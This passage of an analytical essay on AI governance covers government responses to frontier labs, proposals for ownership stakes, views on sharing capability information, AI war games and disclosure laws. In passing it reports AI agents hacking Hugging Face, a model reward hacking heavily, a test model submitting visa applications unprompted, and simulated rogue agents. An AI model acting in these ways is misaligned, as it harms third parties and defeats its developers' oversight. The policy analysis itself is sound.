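Some observers attributed the June order to a dispute that had started months earlier. The Defense Department wanted AI suppliers to agree that it could use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department refused. In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using Claude in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

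In Kahn's account, this dispute was about terms of use. Nobody claimed that Claude had become too powerful to leave in private hands, and the main measures came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The measures also went in the opposite direction from the one Bostrom feared, since a government that wanted to take over the most capable AI would be unlikely to start by forbidding its own agencies to use it.

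Capability still played an indirect part, because a government has no reason to fight over the terms for a useless product. As models improve, a government loses more when a supplier refuses a particular use, so it has a stronger motive to remove the supplier's right to refuse.

The quarrel makes the June order harder to interpret. Two officials involved in technology policy, David Sacks and the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, had publicly attacked Anthropic, and Sacks called it "woke". Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the government, suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only cause, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

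### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The White House also calls it an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to these controls, as Free Press Journal reported in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

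- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although its text says that making the measures law may eventually make sense. The article links the wording about break-ins to a series of incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. Lab heads had also been asking for a slower pace. Accidents and warnings therefore explain the accord better than test scores do.

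Under the accord, auditors and directors receive most of the information. None of its controls requires a company to tell the public, or even the government, what its best model can do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

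In October, Trump gave the work to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and on what the government should be responsible for. Officials expected the task force to leave the main responsibility for managing risk with the industry, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton emphasized speed, saying "The risk of not being first is high".

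A government that learns how powerful AI has become may decide to help its companies win instead of taking them over. Bostrom leaves this possibility out of his argument about expropriation. Trump has answered calls to slow AI development by pointing to competition with China. If many governments react this way, capability news will do more to intensify the race between countries than to bring about nationalization.

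The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of accidents, and they assigned Michael, now a vice chair, to build a system for laboratories to report break-ins, jailbreaks and similar problems. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks and discussed no new rules.

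Companies have a reason to hide accidents if they expect to be punished for reporting them, and the task force seems to have recognised this. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, says the task force urged agencies to limit the legal liability of developers that report critical incidents. But Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The June order makes that threat believable, so companies are less free to refuse the "voluntary" accord than its text suggests.

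The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force is meant to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". This also looks like a government protecting its country's lead.

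In early December, US officials met the signatories of the AI accord to agree on dates. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

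The meeting also dealt with the closest case so far to capability news by itself, since no customer could use the models involved and no safeguard had failed. On 30 November, Anthropic had disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs more computing power than anyone can practically use, but it worried cryptographers enough that an emergency review group formed. Officials repeated their assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and Reuters mentions no order or other new restriction. The case is only days old, but for now it suggests that governments react more mildly to a striking published result than to a doubtful one about a product already on sale.

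### Proposals for ownership stakes

On 5 June 2026, a week before the export order, Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed Public Wealth Fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies.

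In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating his own plan, under which leading AI companies would give 5% of their shares to the US government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, although earlier press reports had named it among the companies that officials approached.

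Trump returned to the idea in an interview with TIME after the accord. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His precedent was the government's 2025 investment in the chip maker Intel, which bought about 9.9% of the shares for $8.9 billion, without a board seat.

The public argument for these stakes was about money. Trump wanted ordinary Americans to profit from AI, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each person in the country. A government can notice a company of that size without seeing benchmark results. So far, commercial success explains the interest in ownership better than published capabilities do, though investors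 value the companies so highly in large part because of what their models can do.

If a company freely offers the government a stake, that is not expropriation, but the offer is harder to call free once the government has shown it can block sales of the company's best product.

### The argument over state control

Some evidence suggests that capability news prompts talk of nationalization. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who opposes it, notes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people called for it after ChatGPT came out and again after Anthropic said Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release. This is close to what Bostrom predicted, but the calls came from commentators, not officials with the power to act.

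Thierer separates "hard" nationalization, in which the state owns the companies, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both because he thinks competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials who part-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would address worries about AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument focuses on innovation and freedom, and deals less with the risk that a developer discovers, through competition, how to build something it can't control.

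The Cato Institute is more worried about a president who can act without taking ownership. After the June order, the executive can pull a model from the market without publishing its reasons, meeting any set standard or allowing an appeal. A company can hardly challenge a decision in court if it doesn't know the grounds. Cato fears that a president could use this power to punish a company whose chatbot he considers too "woke", and argues that the US constitution protects much of what people do with AI as speech. The Defense Department dispute gives this fear some support, since the government had already penalised Anthropic for a disagreement unrelated to the safety of its models.

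Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses the laboratories of wanting state control for their own benefit. He calls Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments and audits "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit large companies by keeping small competitors out. A big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of an audit, but a small firm that makes many specialised models for businesses cannot. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

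If Sacks is right, a laboratory's warnings about its own models are partly a bid for favourable rules, and governments should discount them as information about capabilities. But a company seeking comfortable regulation would not have wanted the order Anthropic got in June. Anthropic's position has also been fairly consistent. Its statement on the order said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, and in November Amodei again suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. Anthropic may sincerely fear its models and also expect to do well under the rules it proposes.

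Those who want public ownership accept the same warnings as true. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not control it when other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. Ackerman harshly criticizes Anthropic's idea that regulators should block a model above a certain casualty threshold, which he gives as 50 people killed or seriously injured. He sees this as a private company deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

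In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim uses as a model the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that took charge of dams and electricity in a poor part of the American South. In 1921 the car maker Henry Ford offered to buy government factories on the Tennessee River and lease the dam there. Congress refused, and the river's power later came under public control. Kim describes proposals for a similar public role in computing power, electricity and data, and for "golden shares" that would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.

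The comparison has the same weakness as the one with the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. The government had started the dam itself and was refusing to sell it, whereas a public takeover of OpenAI would take something that private investors had paid for. Kim's focus on infrastructure does fit Bostrom's point that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas.

### Who would end up with the power?

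For the political problem, the accord alone is little better than trusting the few executives who keep most of the power over advanced AI. The government has no legal means to enforce their promises. Their auditors and board committees may catch mistakes, but are less likely to stop a chief executive who controls the board and wants to use the technology for himself.

The current mix of an accord and unwritten threats gives the president a veto as well. That could stop a reckless or power-hungry company, but it could also make companies obey a president who wants something harmful, because they might lose their best product if they refused. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would give courts and legislators a say in the decision. Anthropic asked for roughly this in June. Such a law would also be slower, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use.

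A 5% stake without votes would share some of the money but hardly any of the power. It might even weaken the state as a regulator, since an order that cut a company's value by billions would also lose the government money. A golden share, by contrast, carries a veto that gives real influence over decisions, and the result would depend on who used it.

Nationalization would transfer the executives' power to whoever runs the state. The dispute over military uses helps test whether that would be an improvement. Anthropic could refuse to let the government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance because it was a separate organisation with its own contract, lawyers and public voice. If the state had owned it, the refusal would have had to come from employees, a court or Congress. Supporters of public ownership could still answer that nobody elected Amodei or Altman.

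Publishing capability information helps outsiders judge the government as well as companies. In June, the public could see that officials had banned Fable 5 but not what evidence they had. Anthropic's comparison with other models gave voters and legislators at least one side of the case.

### Evidence from China

The Chinese state had ways of controlling technology companies before the recent advances in AI. In 2021 a state-backed firm took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint a director. The stake is in practice a golden share, probably meant to influence online content. The purchase came more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so news about powerful AI did not cause it.

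DeepSeek is a better test. On 20 January 2025, the day it released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. In February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with leading business people. At the end of that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal the country's progress. Press reports in March described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees.

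Official attention to DeepSeek increased around the time it released R1, and travel restrictions on its staff followed. Officials had probably noticed the company earlier, because the invitation to meet the premier must have gone out before R1 caused a sensation abroad. Despite the restrictions, DeepSeek remained a private company and kept releasing its models. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that open science and code make nationalization less attractive, because the state could download R1 like everyone else. The travel restrictions protect the staff's knowledge of what to try next, which the state could not get by downloading the model.

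In China, the absence of a formal takeover is weaker evidence that the government has not intervened than it is in the United States. Anthropic published the American order within hours, criticised it and negotiated in public. If the Chinese government privately told a company to delay a model or share it with the army, the company would be unlikely to announce the instruction, so outsiders would probably not know about it.

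## Specialists' judgements and simulated races

In 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, was deciding how much to publish about what language models could do. Paul Christiano, who ran its parent organisation, wanted it to publish more. At the team's request, he explained why in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) and put rough numbers on benefits and drawbacks that Bostrom had only described.

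Christiano wanted to share test tasks, results, and accounts of what AI agents did well and badly. (An agent is a program that gets a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser.) He also wanted to share details of how testers had built their agents, where these were hard to separate from the results. This goes slightly beyond openness about capabilities, because such details could help others build better agents.

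### Why Christiano favoured sharing

Christiano thought that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company decides how well to guard a model by asking how much harm a thief could do with it, so one that underestimates its model will guard it badly. Even a careful developer can go wrong if it assumes its model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected news of dangerous capabilities to influence policy more than investment. He believed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

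He accepted that the same information would attract money and help researchers improve their models. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms. People who work with language models already have a good idea of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Those who most want to build AI quickly are already limited by shortages of chips, money and trained researchers, so making more people enthusiastic speeds up development less than one might fear.

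Christiano also thought that the world would get back some of the time it lost. If companies buy every available chip this year, they can't get the same boost again until somebody makes more. For work on agents, he guessed that speeding up AI by one day now would slow it by half a day later, though he was open to any figure from zero to nine tenths of a day. He thought a day would be worth about twice as much by then, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly. On those numbers, the gain (0.5 × 2) cancels the loss. If only a fifth of a day came back, the loss would be two and a half times the gain.

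Both sides of this calculation have changed since 2023. Christiano expected information to matter most while AI could still take humanity by surprise, and less once the dangers were obvious. They are more obvious now, but METR's findings inside Anthropic surprised even specialists, so outsiders still have a lot to learn about unreleased systems. As for the harm, if the valuable later days have already begun, there is less time left to make up for a day lost now. Christiano's call for a pause in November 2026 is consistent with his earlier view, since he always valued time most when very powerful AI was close. But his ratio of five or ten to one was a guess about 2023, and it may well be lower today.

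### Would faster progress on agents be safe?

Christiano argued separately that faster progress on agents, specifically, might be neutral or even good for safety. The agents he had in mind divide a job into steps that a person can understand, and the model carries out each step roughly as it predicts a person would want. People can read the steps and intervene. Such agents also let a weak model do more, and he thought weak models were less likely to deceive their makers. He also worried that if companies spent billions of dollars on models and only millions on agents, a little extra money for agents could later make AI much more powerful in a short time.

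Either argument alone could justify publication. If the benefit of better understanding is several times the harm from faster agents, publishing is right despite that harm. If faster agents do no harm, the main objection to publishing results about them disappears, and even a small gain in understanding is enough. One commenter was much less sure than Christiano about agents but still supported sharing test results because of the value of understanding.

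Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also thought sharing was probably good overall, but he disagreed about agents. He expected developers to train them end to end, rewarding the whole system for completing a complicated task and leaving it to work out how. He thought this was the fastest route to capable agents and one of the least safe, because the resulting systems would be hard to inspect. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

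Habryka was closer to the truth about training. The gains of o1 and R1 came from reinforcement learning, which mattered so much by 2026 that several of the developers' safety pauses were pauses in it. Christiano was right that models would do much better when they wrote out their reasoning, as o1 and R1 do. But two of his more specific expectations look wrong. He wrote that even the models of 2023 would avoid a plan that people found unacceptable, but OpenAI's far more capable agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He also thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed "any serious form of reward hacking" (earning the reward without doing the job). By June 2026, one model was cheating so much that METR could hardly measure its time horizon.

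This record badly weakens the argument about agents. It also somewhat weakens the argument from understanding, because acceleration does more harm if the agents it brings are dangerous. By Christiano's figures, though, the harm would have to be at least five times his guess to outweigh the benefits.

Another commenter suggested asking what people would have done anyway. ChaosGPT was an agent told to destroy humanity. If users are going to try the same thing within weeks, a tester who carefully imitates it in a controlled setting before a new model's release adds little danger. Building a much better version that nobody else would have built is harder to defend. The same question applies to published scores, because a developer gives away very little by announcing a result that its rivals were about to reach.

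### The Open Philanthropy survey

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much work on AI risk, faced the same choice a few months later. It wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in the real world. On 10 November 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced one programme for tests of agents and another for studies and forecasts of the models' effects.

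Before the launch, Ajeya Cotra checked whether other specialists thought the plan was harmful, because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most overrates it will probably take it, even if most of the others rightly think it's a mistake. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) describes how she wrote to 47 "relatively senior people" who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She chose people she expected to have independent views, and tried to include academics, AI company staff, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI.

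Her main question was whether, "ignoring opportunity cost", running the request for proposals would "be positive or negative, according to your all-things-considered view". Thirty people answered:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The respondents were less confident than their answers suggest. Cotra defined "Positive" as being about as confident as the person ever gets on disputed questions of AI strategy, which may not be very confident. Kokotajlo chose "Positive" but added, "I'm not confident it's net-positive." When Cotra asked for first instincts, 11 of the 30 said they were torn or found the matter complicated.

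Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. The choice of the 47 is a bigger problem than the missing replies, since Cotra picked them herself and people outside the field of AI risk had no say. She also told them in her email that she wanted to launch the programme and believed its benefits outweighed the harm. The replies were not anonymous, and she had influence over grants in the respondents' field. One critic said that an independent party should have run the survey.

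The respondents' views were also already part of this debate. Christiano was a respondent, and Cotra disclosed that she was married to him and that ARC Evals could not apply for the money. Bostrom also replied, but he is not among the eight people whose answers Cotra published.

Most importantly, the question was about paying outsiders to measure language models, and somebody could support that without wanting a company to announce the abilities of a model it hasn't released. Habryka's answer depended on the project. He leaned positive if the money went to small projects costing less than about $1 million, but thought it would be bad to spend $5 million on training frontier models to act in a wide range of game environments. Cotra did not ask separately about nationalization or anything else to do with the political problem. And unlike a forecast of when AGI will arrive, a judgement that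 better measurement lowers risk can't be scored later.

### Does anyone have a plan for bad news?

Nate Soares of MIRI answered "No idea" in Cotra's survey, and his reason challenges the whole argument for foresight. He wrote that nobody had a "workable plan" for what to do if they discovered that AI had become dangerously capable. He thought tests might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. Even if the tests worked, he expected developers either to carry on regardless or to realise they were in deep trouble and switch to a completely different approach. He would rather people put hard limits on the current kind of AI straight away.

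If Soares is right, publishing results does harm and brings few benefits. Suppose the benefits are five times the harm when people act well on the information, and zero when they don't. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the chance that people act well is above 20%. If the benefits are ten times the harm, the chance has to be above 10%. Both thresholds are low, but Soares's point is that the actual chance might be even lower.

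Cotra's email to the respondents outlined an answer, which was to link precautions to capabilities. A developer decides in advance which safeguards a model needs above a certain level of ability, then applies them when tests show that a model has reached it. OpenAI did this in 2026, when it restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities after classifying them as Critical. It had a plan for that case and followed at least part of it. But restricting who can use a model is fairly easy. Nobody has shown that a developer would stop for years if its tests revealed a system it could not control, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause just as its models were becoming more dangerous.

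Soares also conceded that seeing what AI can do is more or less necessary. He could imagine tests helping people to set sensible limits and check that developers obeyed them, although he did not expect people to use tests that way. He and Christiano roughly agree on this, because a limit on capabilities is useless if no one can measure them. They disagree mainly about whether published measurements will make governments and companies more willing to accept limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limits in November 2026, which is some evidence for Christiano's view, but both companies had seen far more of what AI can do than the public had.

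### Racing in Intelligence Rising

Researchers can also study how people would react to capability news by putting them in the decision-makers' position. Academics have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Its players take the roles of government leaders and company executives. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox describe the early versions, which they had tried at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people.

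One version has eight players. Four are the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the others are the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams divide a limited number of researchers among their projects and roll dice to see which succeed. They can work in public or in secret, so a team knows its own capabilities but may not know its rivals'. This is close to private information in the formal models, except that players can also negotiate, spy on each other and choose what to announce.

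Avin and colleagues found that in almost all games the players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. A later paper by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In a passage quoted by Axios, it reports that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", and that the firms stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally.

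Players raced even though they could hide their work, so a race can start without published capabilities. The games can't show whether publication would have made the racing worse, because nobody compared them with games in which every team's capabilities were public. The designers wanted to learn why players keep research secret and what they do when they suspect a rival of secret research, but the early results Avin and colleagues report don't answer either question.

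Secret research and espionage both came up in at least one of the early games, though Avin and colleagues don't report how often. They also mention players who taxed or broke up technology companies. They give no example of nationalization, even though players in those games could try almost anything. Its absence is weak evidence against Bostrom's fear of expropriation, because the examples are not a complete list.

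The games provide some support for the idea that information helps rivals cooperate. Players often had to agree on safety for all of them to reach a good outcome. They agreed more easily if they started early or recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology that was nearly finished. Players can't recognise that kind of threat if the team building the technology keeps it secret. They also agreed more easily after a major accident, much as real developers paused in the summer of 2026.

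In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035, when several sources confirmed to the *New York Times* that someone had built AGI. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. People knew what the system could do but not whether anybody could control it, as one would expect if Bostrom is right that capabilities are easier to judge than safety.

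### Games in which a government takes the warning seriously

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project runs games that last six hours or more, in which players represent governments, AI companies, the safety community and the AI itself. Whoever plays the AI draws its goals at random, so they may or may not match its makers' goals.

One participant described two of these games. In one, a competent US government took the risk of extinction very seriously and led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. The participant noted that China has much less leverage than the United States. Two games are very little evidence, but they suggest that a warning's value depends heavily on who believes it. Publication may achieve almost nothing if it persuades only governments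 that lack the power to slow the leading companies.

The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of shorter simulations for officials, executives and academics, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first published report on these simulations, explains that each one presents a crisis for American security or the economy that is also a step towards far more powerful AI. Rich Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

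A second report with the same main title, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Between 10 and 16 people play the US president's senior security advisers. They first learn of a huge cyberattack that nobody can trace. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it and are spreading through the world's computer networks.

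All the players are on the same side and get the same briefing, so the exercise can't show whether capability news makes rivals race. It is more useful as a test of foresight. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many said the government could not analyse AI models quickly enough and might need help from AI companies, where most of the experts work. They also wanted a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis, and said the United States had not done the thinking to produce one. Soares had said something similar two years earlier.

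Published test scores would have helped these players only a little. They might have learned in advance from a high score that an AI was capable of such an attack, and prepared backup systems. But during the crisis they needed to know what particular agents were doing on particular networks, and only the networks' owners or operators could have provided that information. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, not through laws passed in advance. If they are right, foresight may be useful mainly for improving emergency plans.

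### How far to trust role-play

Some evidence supports role-play as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong on real conflicts, in which both experts and novices predicted outcomes badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the decisions people had actually made. But those predictions could be checked against known outcomes, which is not yet possible for a game about superintelligence.

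The rules may also produce some of the racing. A player who receives researchers every turn and has a chart of technologies to unlock will naturally try to unlock them, and stopping would make the game dull. The designers chose a fast timeline, partly because it is more dramatic, and they tell players about this bias afterwards. Many players had little idea what the head of an AI laboratory cares about or can do. In the freer games, the outcome of each action depended heavily on what the person running the game believed about AI. A participant in one of the AI Futures games complained that the organiser had time only for quick, improvised rulings.

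We also can't infer probabilities from the results. Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious, and suggested that about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This is a good way to discover possibilities that forecasters overlook. But if a government seized a company in one game out of 20, that might just be because a player was following this advice.

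Organisers could get better evidence by running one scenario many times and deciding at random whether each team sees its rivals' capabilities. This would take a lot of games, because if players raced in 15 out of 20 games with public information and 10 out of 20 without it, the difference could easily be chance. RAND's format takes two hours and needs no preparation, so an experiment on that scale is practical, although RAND would have to divide the players into rival teams.

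The specialists' opinions are also not independent of the games. Kokotajlo answered Cotra's survey, argued publicly against secret development and leads the group that runs the AI Futures games. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey's subject matter and is among the donors to the RAND centre behind the exercises, though RAND says its donors do not influence its findings. When people who share funders, colleagues and assumptions agree that more information would help, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that conclusion separately.

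## Rules for telling some audiences and not others

Publishing a result informs everyone, including rivals and governments. Bostrom thought that some developers might instead tell only the people who would use the information well, and that technocrats and advocates of direct democracy would disagree about this. The technocrats might cite the European debate over genetically modified crops, where useful technology might have met fewer obstacles if scientific and political elites had dominated the discussion.

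The dispute is partly about who decides which audiences are told. A developer free to choose can brief the officials who admire it and avoid those who might stop it. A disclosure law takes away some of that freedom, because legislators decide in advance what the public sees, what a regulator sees, and how soon.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework has to explain whether and how the developer assesses and manages such risks, but the law sets no standard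 for it to meet.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a large developer must also publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results, according to the National Law Review. This rule requires openness about capabilities in Bostrom's sense. But the report isn't due until release, so a company can use a model internally for months without the public knowing anything about it.

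The state learns some things that the public does not. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the statute, as Counsel Stack reprints it, the report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

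Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Companies can submit these summaries confidentially through the office's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries cover risk rather than capability, so a company could report that it considers the danger low without mentioning that its best model has become twice as good at programming.

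Members of the public cannot obtain the incident reports through California's public records law. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the state may still share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

### Rules in Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more information than the public. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission may therefore hear about a model while the developer is still training it.

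Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework. By the time they put a model on the European market, they also give it a report on what the model can do, what risks they found and why they consider those risks acceptable. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The public receives only summaries, which can leave out commercial secrets, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

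Most of the European duties apply to models on the European market, so if an American company uses a model only in its own offices and never plans to sell it in Europe, the Commission has little right to be told about it. California's quarterly summaries cover more internal deployment, though they contain little detail.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor and legislature rewrote it to resemble California's SB 53, and *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". For example, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, as in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Because the amended act follows SB 53 so closely, it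 will probably treat internal use much as SB 53 does.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state. Unlike the other two laws, it also requires outside audits from 2028. Regulators could use the audits to check whether a company follows its published framework. But 2028 is a long way off in this field. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow about eightfold in the year before the first audits.

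CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says these laws show an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Compulsory transparency is also the least costly starting point for companies. Cal OES notes that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, and that the law was meant to make the reporting consistent and sufficient.

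### What the rules have produced so far

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and their co-authors write that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A law that makes companies disclose what they know should help officials decide when to act. This reasoning is close to Bostrom's argument for foresight.

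Outsiders can't yet tell whether California's incident reporting has worked, because the reports are confidential. The state will start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rivals will learn almost nothing from these about who is ahead, and voters will learn little about which company had an accident. An incident from January might not appear until a year later, when the model involved could be several generations old.

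The accidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in the law. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the attack. The public found out because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident is of little use while the developer doesn't know what its systems have done.

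Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to propose stronger rules. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings. He also wanted a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, which had been part of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. He changed his mind in response to public alarm about accidents that everyone could read about, and there is no sign that a confidential report under SB 53 persuaded him.

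The agencies' proposals, released in November, would let the state see much more of the companies' internal work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and a duty to disclose how much computing power a company uses to automate AI development. Officials could use that figure to detect early the kind of acceleration METR found at Anthropic, but competitors would also be very interested in it. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

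In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The state wants companies to report more accidents, and sooner, while it is suing one of them over accidents. A lawyer who read both announcements would probably advise a company to report only what the law requires.

### Sorting information by risk

Governments must also decide what to tell each other. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and in 2024 the institutes formed an international network. The British and American institutes have the best access to leading developers, so they have information the others lack. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for them to decide what to pass on.

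Her method asks two questions about any piece of information that would be useful to share. Could it be sensitive or proprietary? And if it leaked, could it advance research on capabilities or increase risks to national security? The answers put it into one of three classes:

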